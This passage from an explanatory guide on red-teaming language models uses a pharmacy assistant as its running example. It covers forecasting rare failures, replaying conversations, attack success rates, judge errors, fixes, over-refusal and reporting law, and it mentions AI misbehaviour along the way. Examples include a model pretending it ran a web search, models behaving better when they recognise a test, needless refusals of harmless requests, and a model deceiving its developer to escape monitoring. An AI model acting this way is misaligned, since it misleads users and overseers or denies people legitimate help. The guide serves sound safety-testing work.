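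Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions, so they could forecast from a small sample and check the result against the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried for worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

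A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it may lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

The average error in worst-query risk was 1.7 on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so they would matter little for a single query but could matter a great deal over a billion queries.

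Most of the forecasts also predicted a substitute for harm, the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues used this measure because measuring a probability of one in a million by repeated sampling would take millions of answers per query. It misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. The forecasts were still good. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

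The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when customers change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. They tested only models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, which are long out of date, and only deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. This error showed no clear trend as models got larger.

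This was a harsh test, because the forecasts used only 44 prompts. The ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample, too large a share to count as extreme. In a related analysis of a small model, forecasts of offensive words were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of some other measures, such as the toxicity of a conversation's text, were also too high on average. Forecasts from the straight line can evidently be too low or too high, and more data does not steadily improve them.

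Schwarzer and Niekum identify two reasons why extrapolating from test scores can fail. The scores may not follow a straight line far beyond the test, or the test may miss a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, a strong type of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts would miss it 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would include it 94% of the time. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts could not predict what the strong attacks would do.

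Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, using their own estimates of harm. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had some wordings in the test set and others in the set standing in for deployment. Their results therefore show that the method can make accurate forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for unfamiliar requests.

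If a line like this points to a serious risk at 10 million conversations, the pharmacy's team has good reason to investigate the ten worst inputs. A line that points to a low risk is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

### Replaying real conversations

For failures that are not extremely rare, a developer can estimate the rate more directly by testing the new model on recent requests to an old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. A program removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations and picks user messages at random. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to that point, discards the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Automated judges count the failures. After release, the same judges examine real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI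 can check its predictions.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. Most predictions for three models were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

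Among failures whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as a simple forecast that the new model would fail as often as the last one. Replay did beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories with larger changes in failure rate.

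Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict customers' behaviour. But the models were closely related, and people used them in similar ways. A product with a new ability, such as ordering medicines, could attract requests that nobody had sent before.

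Replay can't reliably estimate the rarest risks either. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

The pharmacy has no earlier assistant, but it could replay any records it has of customers' questions to its staff, if privacy law allows. It could also use a public collection of chats. When Williams and colleagues used one from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which was still small enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But such a collection would contain few questions about medicines, so a small pilot with real customers would probably be more useful.

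### When attack success rates can be compared

Red-teaming reports usually give an attack success rate, and readers naturally compare these rates across reports. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are sound only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

The number of attempts often violates the first condition. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

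1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Two teams could report success rates of 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same system if they allowed it different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published example in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but gave their method 392 answers to achieve each goal and the rival only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

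A team can't use the average success rate alone to predict how many harmful goals will succeed over repeated attempts. Suppose it has 100 goals and an average success rate of 2% per attempt. If every goal has a 2% chance per attempt, about 64 of them will succeed at least once in 50 attempts on each. If two goals always succeed and the others never do, only two will. The team therefore has to record the results for each goal.

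The model's settings can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how much randomness Llama 2 used when choosing words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests slightly more likely to succeed and others less likely, so the average barely changed.

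They also sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a lot of randomness and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone who claims an elaborate attack is effective should first show that it beats repeating the plain request.

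The pharmacy should report both kinds of rate. Most customers ask something once, so it can estimate how many failures they will encounter by multiplying the single-attempt rate by the number of conversations. For a forger, it should use the chance of succeeding within the number of attempts the threat model allows. If the pharmacy blocks an account after five refusals, a rate based on 50 attempts may greatly overstate the danger, unless the forger can easily open new accounts.

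The goals have to match as well. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from that earlier study, all supposedly forbidden by AI companies' policies. Some were harmless, such as one asking how adult websites charge subscribers. They judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. When a model gives useful answers to such requests, the answers count as successful attacks and raise its attack success rate.

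### How judges change the rate

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, the measured rate depends on the judge's mistakes. If the judge catches a share *c* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe replies, then on average

measured rate = *c* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe although the two are equally safe, and the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem because it is the same for both.

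A team that knows *c* and *f* can work backwards to the true rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 attacks on the pharmacy's assistant, the judge caught 90% of failures, wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, and flagged 288 replies in all:

(2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%

The correction recovers the right answer, but it is sensitive to errors in the estimate of how often the judge flags harmless replies. If that rate is actually 2.5%, the same 288 flags imply a true failure rate of only about 0.4%. When failures are rare, the pharmacists should count the real failures among the flagged replies instead of relying on the correction.

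Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies will report a success for 64% of goals after 50 attempts, even if every reply was safe. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that tries many variations until one works had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

That correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends giving the corrected rate alongside the reported rate, with the judge's precision and the share of real failures the judge catches. Both shares matter because multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the failures the judge missed.

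The same study tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled, then tried to mislead the judges. Surrounding harmful text with harmless-sounding remarks made general chat models acting as judges reverse their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A classifier built for judging reversed its verdicts at most 6.7% of the time, although a stronger attack that used its published weights reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts. A judge that does well on ordinary replies may do badly on those produced by an attack.

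Judges sometimes disagree because they define a successful attack differently, not because one of them has made a mistake. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two models, all produced by one method of attack. The table compares the verdicts of two of these judges with the labels one of the researchers assigned.

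| Judge | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 looks safer in the HarmBench row but less safe in the last row. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads the reply without the request, flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

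Wan and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to judges often confusing whether the model did what the request asked with whether the result could cause harm. For example, a model asked for fake news might comply by writing a pirate story so absurd that it would fool nobody, and it is hard to see who would be hurt. In their own labels, Wan and colleagues applied different standards to different subjects. Instructions for a weapon counted even if they would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

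The study used two old models and one person's labels, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The recommendation to state the definition, cutoff and judge, and to check the judge against a small labelled sample, applies equally to current systems. The pharmacy could count a missing warning as a failure only if a customer who followed the reply might take an unsafe combination. A reply that omits the standard wording but tells the customer to call a pharmacist first would then pass.

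### What people could do without the model

A harmful reply may add little to the danger if the same information is on the first page of web search results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful content appears. Reports rarely show whether anyone could use the content, or what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools.

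They recommend experiments with at least three conditions. People attempt a task with ordinary resources such as a search engine, the AI attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the AI's help. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work. The main measure is the *uplift ratio*:

performance with the AI / performance without it

If 10% of volunteers complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it with the assistant, the ratio of the success rates is 3. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, and they have to show that success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one.

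Reports should give the underlying success rates alongside the ratio. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% has the same ratio as one from 10% to 50%, but the second gives far more people a dangerous ability. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite when nobody succeeds without the AI, and regard this as a sign of an entirely new capability. A small study may not support that conclusion, because if none of 20 volunteers succeeds without the AI, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

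Small studies can also be falsely reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real increase in dangerous ability is worse than raising a false alarm, so a study should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that matters. They found that existing studies, including some by leading AI companies, often had too few participants or no proper comparison group. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, but the case for a comparison group is strong when the worry is that a model helps someone do harm.

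The comparison matters less for some other failures. If the assistant reveals a customer's prescriptions, a search engine would not have supplied them, and the pharmacy has broken its duty even if they were available elsewhere. For these failures, an attack success rate is a reasonable place to start.

For accidents, the useful comparison is between the assistant's failure rate and what would have happened without it. Suppose the assistant omits a vital warning in 2% of conversations about dangerous combinations. If 10% of those customers would otherwise have taken the tablets unwarned because they never read leaflets, the assistant prevents four out of five of these cases. If they would instead have phoned a pharmacist, who forgets the warning 0.5% of the time, the assistant makes such cases four times as common. The pharmacy can find out which is closer to the truth by asking customers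 in the pilot what they would have done without the assistant.

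## Acting on the findings and testing again, before and after release

The pharmacy's team now knows how its assistant fails and roughly how often, but nobody is safer until somebody changes the assistant. The change may work only on the conversations the testers happened to record, or it may stop the assistant from answering questions it used to answer well.

### From a finding to an owner

The first step after a finding is to reproduce it. The tester and engineer did this for patient confusion, in which the assistant treated a daughter as if she had her mother's heart condition, and got three failures in 20 runs. The team should record that count and the system version so it can compare the failure rates before and after the fix.

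The next step is to rate the severity of each finding. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the scheme used at Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers and other clients. Graders give each conversation two scores. They first score how harmful the request was, before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, judged by what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine whether the finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). For example, a working tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

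Reading the request first is worth copying, but Scale's scheme is for misuse, and the pharmacy's worst failures happen to people who mean no harm. For those failures, the team should ask how badly the reply could hurt someone and whether anybody would catch the mistake first. A pharmacist at the counter may notice a wrong dose on a new order, but nobody will notice if the tablets are already in the mother's cupboard.

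The team should decide what action each rating requires before it has any findings to rate. For example, a P0 could mean switching off the feature the same day, and a P1 could mean delaying launch until the retest is clean. Otherwise, people who disagree about the launch date will argue about the rating instead.

Each finding then needs an owner. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team is responsible only for identifying risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. This lets testers report a problem without worrying about what the repair will involve, but it can also mean that neither team follows up. The pharmacy should name one person who can either order a fix or accept the risk in writing, with a review date. The red team, not the owner, should decide when the finding is closed.

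### Changing the model or the product

A developer can train the model to behave differently, which helps every product built on it. But training takes time and can change behaviour unrelated to the finding. Training on examples of bad behaviour may also make later instances of it harder to identify, according to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

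The pharmacy rents its model and can't retrain it, but it can change the product. It could add a standing instruction for the model to ask who each medicine is for. This would take an hour to write, but the model may sometimes ignore it. The pharmacy could also make customers choose one patient from a menu before the conversation starts. The menu would take longer to build, but it would remove most of the model's opportunities to confuse one patient with another.

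Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a single weakness may need several mitigations, and some failures don't show up in any single reply. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a developer may have to enforce some policies by monitoring use or acting against accounts. For example, someone who asks for help with a forged prescription in 50 slightly different ways may be refused 49 times and helped once. A limit on refusals per account would stop them sooner than improving the model's refusals would.

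For patient confusion, the pharmacy could add the instruction today and build the menu next month. It should also report the failure to the company that trained the model, because a hospital renting the same model may have the same problem, and the pharmacy's menu wouldn't help the hospital's patients.

### When a fix has memorised its tests

Suppose the team has 200 prompts designed to cause patient confusion. It gives them to an engineer, who changes the system until most of the prompts stop working. A colleague then writes 200 new variants and runs them on both the old and new versions of the system.

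| Prompts | Success before the fix | Success after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The original 200 | 30% | 3% |
| 200 fresh variants | 30% | 18% |

The fix seems to have removed nine in ten failures on the original prompts, but it removed only four in ten on the variants. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since a result of 18% from 200 prompts suggests a true rate between about 13% and 24%. The engineer probably fixed something the original prompts had in common. If most of them mentioned a mother, a filter that detects mentions of mothers would do very well on those prompts but would miss a prompt from a father asking about his two sons.

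The 30% in the second row is easy to leave out, but the 18% is hard to interpret without it. If the old version had also failed on 18% of the variants, the fix would have had no effect on them.

The variants should differ in more than wording. They could involve different relatives, medicines or question orders, or a customer who asks about her dog's tablets and then her own. Someone who didn't make the fix should write them, and the engineer shouldn't see them until the retest is over. Once the engineer has read the failures and changed the system again, those 200 variants, like the originals, are no longer unseen, so the next retest needs new ones.

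The number of reruns also matters for a single conversation. The daughter's conversation failed in 15% of runs, so 20 reruns without a failure are fairly good evidence of some improvement. But by the rule of three, the team would need about 300 such reruns to be confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

New variants written by a colleague are milder than what a determined attacker would try. For the planted leaflets, the team should have an automated attacker search from scratch for attacks that work on the repaired system. If the developer has trained the model on that attacker's output, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, the team should retest with a different one.

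### Several rounds of breaking and fixing

A *break-fix cycle* consists of repeated rounds of finding failures, mending them and attacking again. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft used one on a family of language models small enough, in one case, to run on a phone. Each round had five stages:

1. The training team collected safety examples from public datasets and wrote new ones based on the red team's reports.
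2. It trained the models on them, mixed with ordinary examples.
3. It ran benchmarks on several candidate versions and chose which to send to the red team.
4. The red team attacked those versions.
5. The benchmark results and the red team's findings together showed what to work on in the next round.

The third stage saved human effort because the red team attacked only the most promising candidates. The red team was independent of the people doing the training and took its categories of harm from a company standard, so those categories didn't necessarily match the ones in the training data. This helps guard against testing only what the training had covered.

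The testers imitated two kinds of people. The first was an ordinary chatbot user who asks for harmful content outright, in a single message or over several turns. GPT-4 played the user in the longer conversations. The second knew some tricks, such as encoding a request, using a public jailbreak, or starting innocently and escalating. A program scored the replies, and people checked and corrected its scores.

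After several rounds, the models gave harmful replies to a set of the red team's prompts 75% less often, on average across the categories of harm. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* compares models without any safety training to models that had been through the whole process, so the result shows that the training worked, but not how much the later rounds added to the first. The paper concludes that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single one typically can. This is plausible, since a second round can target failures that nobody knew about during the first, but the published figures don't test it.

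A second reason for caution is that the 75% comes from prompts the red team had used, and the red team's reports had shaped the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore be of the kind in the first row of the table above. Testing fresh variants of the prompts would have shown whether it was, but the report gives no results for such a test.

### Testing harmless requests again

The easiest way to reduce harmful replies is to refuse more often. If a retest contains only attacks, this will raise the system's score, and a system that refused everything would score perfectly.

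The Phi-3 team measured this with XSTest, a public benchmark for detecting models that refuse too much. It has 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer.

| Model | Refused harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts but also 66 of the 250 harmless ones. Everyday users would see far fewer needless refusals, because the benchmark concentrates on difficult cases. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* rightly describes a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. But Llama-3 refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium did, and only a fifth as many of the harmless ones. A developer whose fix causes many needless refusals should look for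 a better fix before concluding that safety requires them.

Needless refusals can do more damage than the original failure. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's 10 million conversations concern two people, and the fix reduces how often the assistant mixes them up from 15% to 3%, preventing 12,000 failures. If the fix also makes the assistant needlessly refuse 2% of the remaining conversations, 198,000 customers go without an answer, and some of them will guess the dose.

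The team's first set of probes had only ten conversations about one person. If the model refuses 2% of such conversations, ten probes would show no refusals about 82% of the time. The team would need about 150 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Most of these should test cases close to the new rule, such as a customer who mentions her mother only as the person who recommended the shop.

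Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write four requests on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the requests become riskier. The pharmacy could do the same with sleeping tablets, starting with how long before bed to take one and ending with how many would be fatal. A fix that makes the assistant equally cautious about all four requests is too restrictive.

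### Keeping the finding as a permanent test

A repaired failure can come back when somebody changes the system for another reason, so the team should turn each important finding into a repeatable test. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3, its image generator. Ahmad and colleagues describe how red-teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps concerning misleading images, self-harm and jailbreaks that led to sexually explicit pictures. For some of these areas, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate a much larger set of prompts from the testers' originals.

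A user's request went first to a language model, which wrote the prompt that DALL-E 3 would draw. The tests used a classifier built on GPT-4 to check whether that language model had refused each offending request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy. OpenAI could therefore repeat the tests on a new version quickly and cheaply, without anyone looking at disturbing pictures.

However, a check on the prompt can miss a problem in the picture, as happened when innocent-sounding descriptions got past an earlier DALL-E's defences. GPT-4 also both wrote the extra prompts and graded the results, so a kind of request that it didn't classify as harmful could have been missing from the tests and overlooked in the grading. Having people check a small sample of finished pictures would be a sensible addition.

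The pharmacy might build up 400 permanent test conversations in this way. Running each five times costs $40 at two cents a conversation, so the team can afford to do it after every change. Each test should come with the rule it checks and the failure rate the pharmacy will tolerate. If a typical run has a 1% chance of failing, about 20 of the 2,000 runs will fail even when nothing has got worse. If the team blocked every release that failed any test, it would never release anything, and people would soon ignore the policy. The team could instead investigate every severe failure and compare the number of other failures with the previous version's.

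Permanent tests become less useful over time because engineers get used to them and developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. The team should replace some of the tests every few months and keep some private.

### What should reopen testing

Running the permanent tests only shows whether known failures have returned. Some changes call for new ones. The examples in the table are invented.

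| Change | Example at the pharmacy | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the rented model | All permanent tests, then a day of exploratory testing |
| New tool | The assistant can place orders | Whether planted text can trigger an order |
| New language | The assistant starts answering in Polish | The gravest risks, with Polish-speaking testers and judges |
| New market | The chain opens branches abroad | Brand names, and which medicines need a prescription |
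| New class of attack | Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions | That attack against every high-priority target |
| Incident | A customer goes to hospital after following advice | The same conversation, its variants and related failure types |

The supplier can introduce a new version without anyone at the pharmacy doing anything. The pharmacy's contract should require the supplier to give notice when it does, and the team should run the permanent tests every week in case the notice doesn't come.

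The EU code has a similar list of reasons for a developer to update its safety report on a model, including new abilities, new tools, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. Incidents involving a similar model also count, which makes sense because a weakness in one company's model often exists in another's. The list also includes developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. For example, if someone shows that a judge misses half of all failures, every clean result from that judge needs to be rechecked, even though the product hasn't changed. When a developer deliberately changes the model, the code requires it to complete the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

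### Evidence that arrives after release

Once customers are using the assistant, the pharmacy has several new sources of information. They overlap less than one might expect.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Failures that annoy or frighten people | Mistakes the user can't recognise |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of use | New uses and common failures | Rare cases, and what the customer did next |
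| Incident databases | Harm that has already happened, including elsewhere | Near misses, and how common the harm is |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that skilled outsiders can demonstrate | Anything that earns no reward |
| Public attack competitions | How defences hold up against many attackers | Accidents, and goals the organisers didn't set |
| Outside researchers | Problems the company overlooked or played down | Whatever they lack the access or legal protection to study |

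User reports are easy to collect and often reveal unexpected problems, but their number is a poor guide to severity. Suppose 500 of the pharmacy's customers a month get a reply that omits a vital warning. Most don't realize anything is missing, so only one in 1,000 complains. Another 40 get a rude reply, and a quarter of them complain. The pharmacy will receive ten complaints a month about rudeness and one every two months about the missing warning.

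Analyzing conversations can reveal some of what customers don't report. A program can remove names, sort conversations into groups and give staff only the totals. If 3% of conversations are about pets, the team has found a use that nobody tested. But a program that hides any group smaller than 50 customers to protect their identities will also hide a failure that has affected 20. Analyzing conversations also can't show whether the customer took the tablets.

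An incident database is most useful for learning from other people's accidents. The pharmacy may have had no case of an assistant recommending an adult's dose for a child, but if the database has one from another company, the team can test for it right away. The team can't use the database to estimate how likely the failure is, because nobody records the conversations in which nothing went wrong. A rise in reports may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

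The EU code lists several of these sources, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and public forums, as examples of ways to monitor a model after release. A developer can choose among them.

### Bounties and competitions

Unlike a red-team campaign, a bug bounty can stay open for years. The company pays only for flaws that meet published conditions, and those conditions largely determine what people look for. If the pharmacy paid $5,000 for a way to see another customer's prescriptions and nothing for examples of bad advice, it would learn far more about the security of its database than about the quality of its advice. It could also pay for reports of advice that confuses patients, but it would have to define confusion precisely enough to settle disputes over who gets paid.

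Competitions attract far more people for a short time. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. The competitions supply attacks for the benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't check the items, but a published set would probably become useless much sooner.

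From November 16 to 27, 2026, the competition's 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. A company that invited 20 people with the same mix of ability to attack a well-defended model might see very few breaks and wrongly conclude that the model was safe from everyone.

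The tracker is good for comparing models, since many of them take the same tests. In November, a single attempt to get past the safeguards against chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. These figures give the pharmacy a reason to prefer one supplier over another only if the risks tested are similar to its own, and chemical weapons pose very different risks from heart tablets. The tracker also covers ordinary behaviour, such as how often agents cheat on tasks, but it can't test the pharmacy's leaflets or its database.

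### Outside researchers and flaw reports

A researcher who gets a model to reveal private data without being invited to test it may have broken the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued for reporting the flaw. Some researchers will keep quiet, and others will post the flaw on social media, where attackers can read it before the company has a fix.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind the reporting of software security flaws. It recommends three changes. First, researchers should use a standard form for flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make reports easier to reproduce and sort. Second, AI companies should run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (a "safe harbour").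 Third, someone should build a system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

The last recommendation is probably the hardest to carry out. A flaw reported in the pharmacy's assistant might also concern the company that trained the model and hundreds of other businesses that rent it. Telling all of them quickly protects more customers, but it also lets more people know about the flaw before anyone has fixed it. Software companies face the same dilemma and usually agree on a date for publication. That works less well when a flaw has no known fix, as with many jailbreaks, because waiting for a fix could mean never publishing.

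The EU code gives some researchers part of what Longpre and colleagues want. Developers who sign it agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

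Another clause forbids a developer to train its models on the evaluators' test conversations without their permission. This helps prevent memorised fixes, so an evaluator can repeat the same tests after a repair and still learn something. But all these protections are for independent evaluators studying large-scale risks, so a pharmacist who finds a dangerous reply at home would be unwise to rely on them.

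### What the law requires

The code is voluntary, but it rests on binding European rules. These have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company may follow the code or show in some other way that it complies with the rules. The safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The people who led the drafting assumed this chapter would apply to five to 15 companies.

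The code does require evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Red-teaming is only one of the methods it gives as examples. The purpose of the testing is to improve understanding of the particular systemic risk under study, so a developer exploring how its model might help with a cyberattack would satisfy the requirement. The developer would not have to look for something like patient confusion, and the code sets no minimum number of hours or testers.

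Signatories must normally also have independent outside evaluators assess the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the relevant appendix, signatories are excused if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

Two American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially modified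 model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Each developer's framework must explain how it decides what counts as "substantially modified", which gives the developer considerable influence over when it must report again.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds as California's law and nearly the same disclosure duties. The two laws differ most in how quickly developers must report incidents.

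| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testing | Required of signatories | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| One person dies after following a model's bad advice | Report within 10 days | No duty to report | No duty to report |

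The last row follows from the definitions. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A single death counts as a critical safety incident only in special circumstances, such as when the developer has lost control of the model. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the developer doesn't have to report this when a red team provokes it in a test designed to do so.

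California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. New York partly addresses this by starting its period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, but a developer still can't form that belief about something it never looked for.

Neither state requires red-teaming by name, but both require a large developer to comply with its own published framework. In New York, failing to do so can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A developer that promises to red-team every new model can therefore be fined for skipping one. Because promising less reduces this risk, companies may be tempted to write vague frameworks. The effect of these laws will depend largely on how closely the states check compliance. EconoTimes'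 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit on November 17, 2026, to enforce the law.

California and New York both exempt the incident reports from public-records requests, so other companies' red teams will learn little from them. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. These may show which kinds of failure are becoming more common, but they probably won't be detailed enough to write a test from.

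None of these duties apply to the pharmacy, because it hasn't trained its own model. They may well apply to the company whose model it rents. Under the EU code, developers should make it easy for businesses further down the supply chain to report serious incidents to them. The pharmacy should find out before launch where to send such a report and who will read it.

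## Judging what a finished exercise shows

The pharmacy has attacked its assistant, fixed what it could and attacked again. Someone now has to write down what this work showed, and managers and customers may read that statement as a promise. Successful attacks are usually much stronger evidence than failed ones.

### What successes and failures prove

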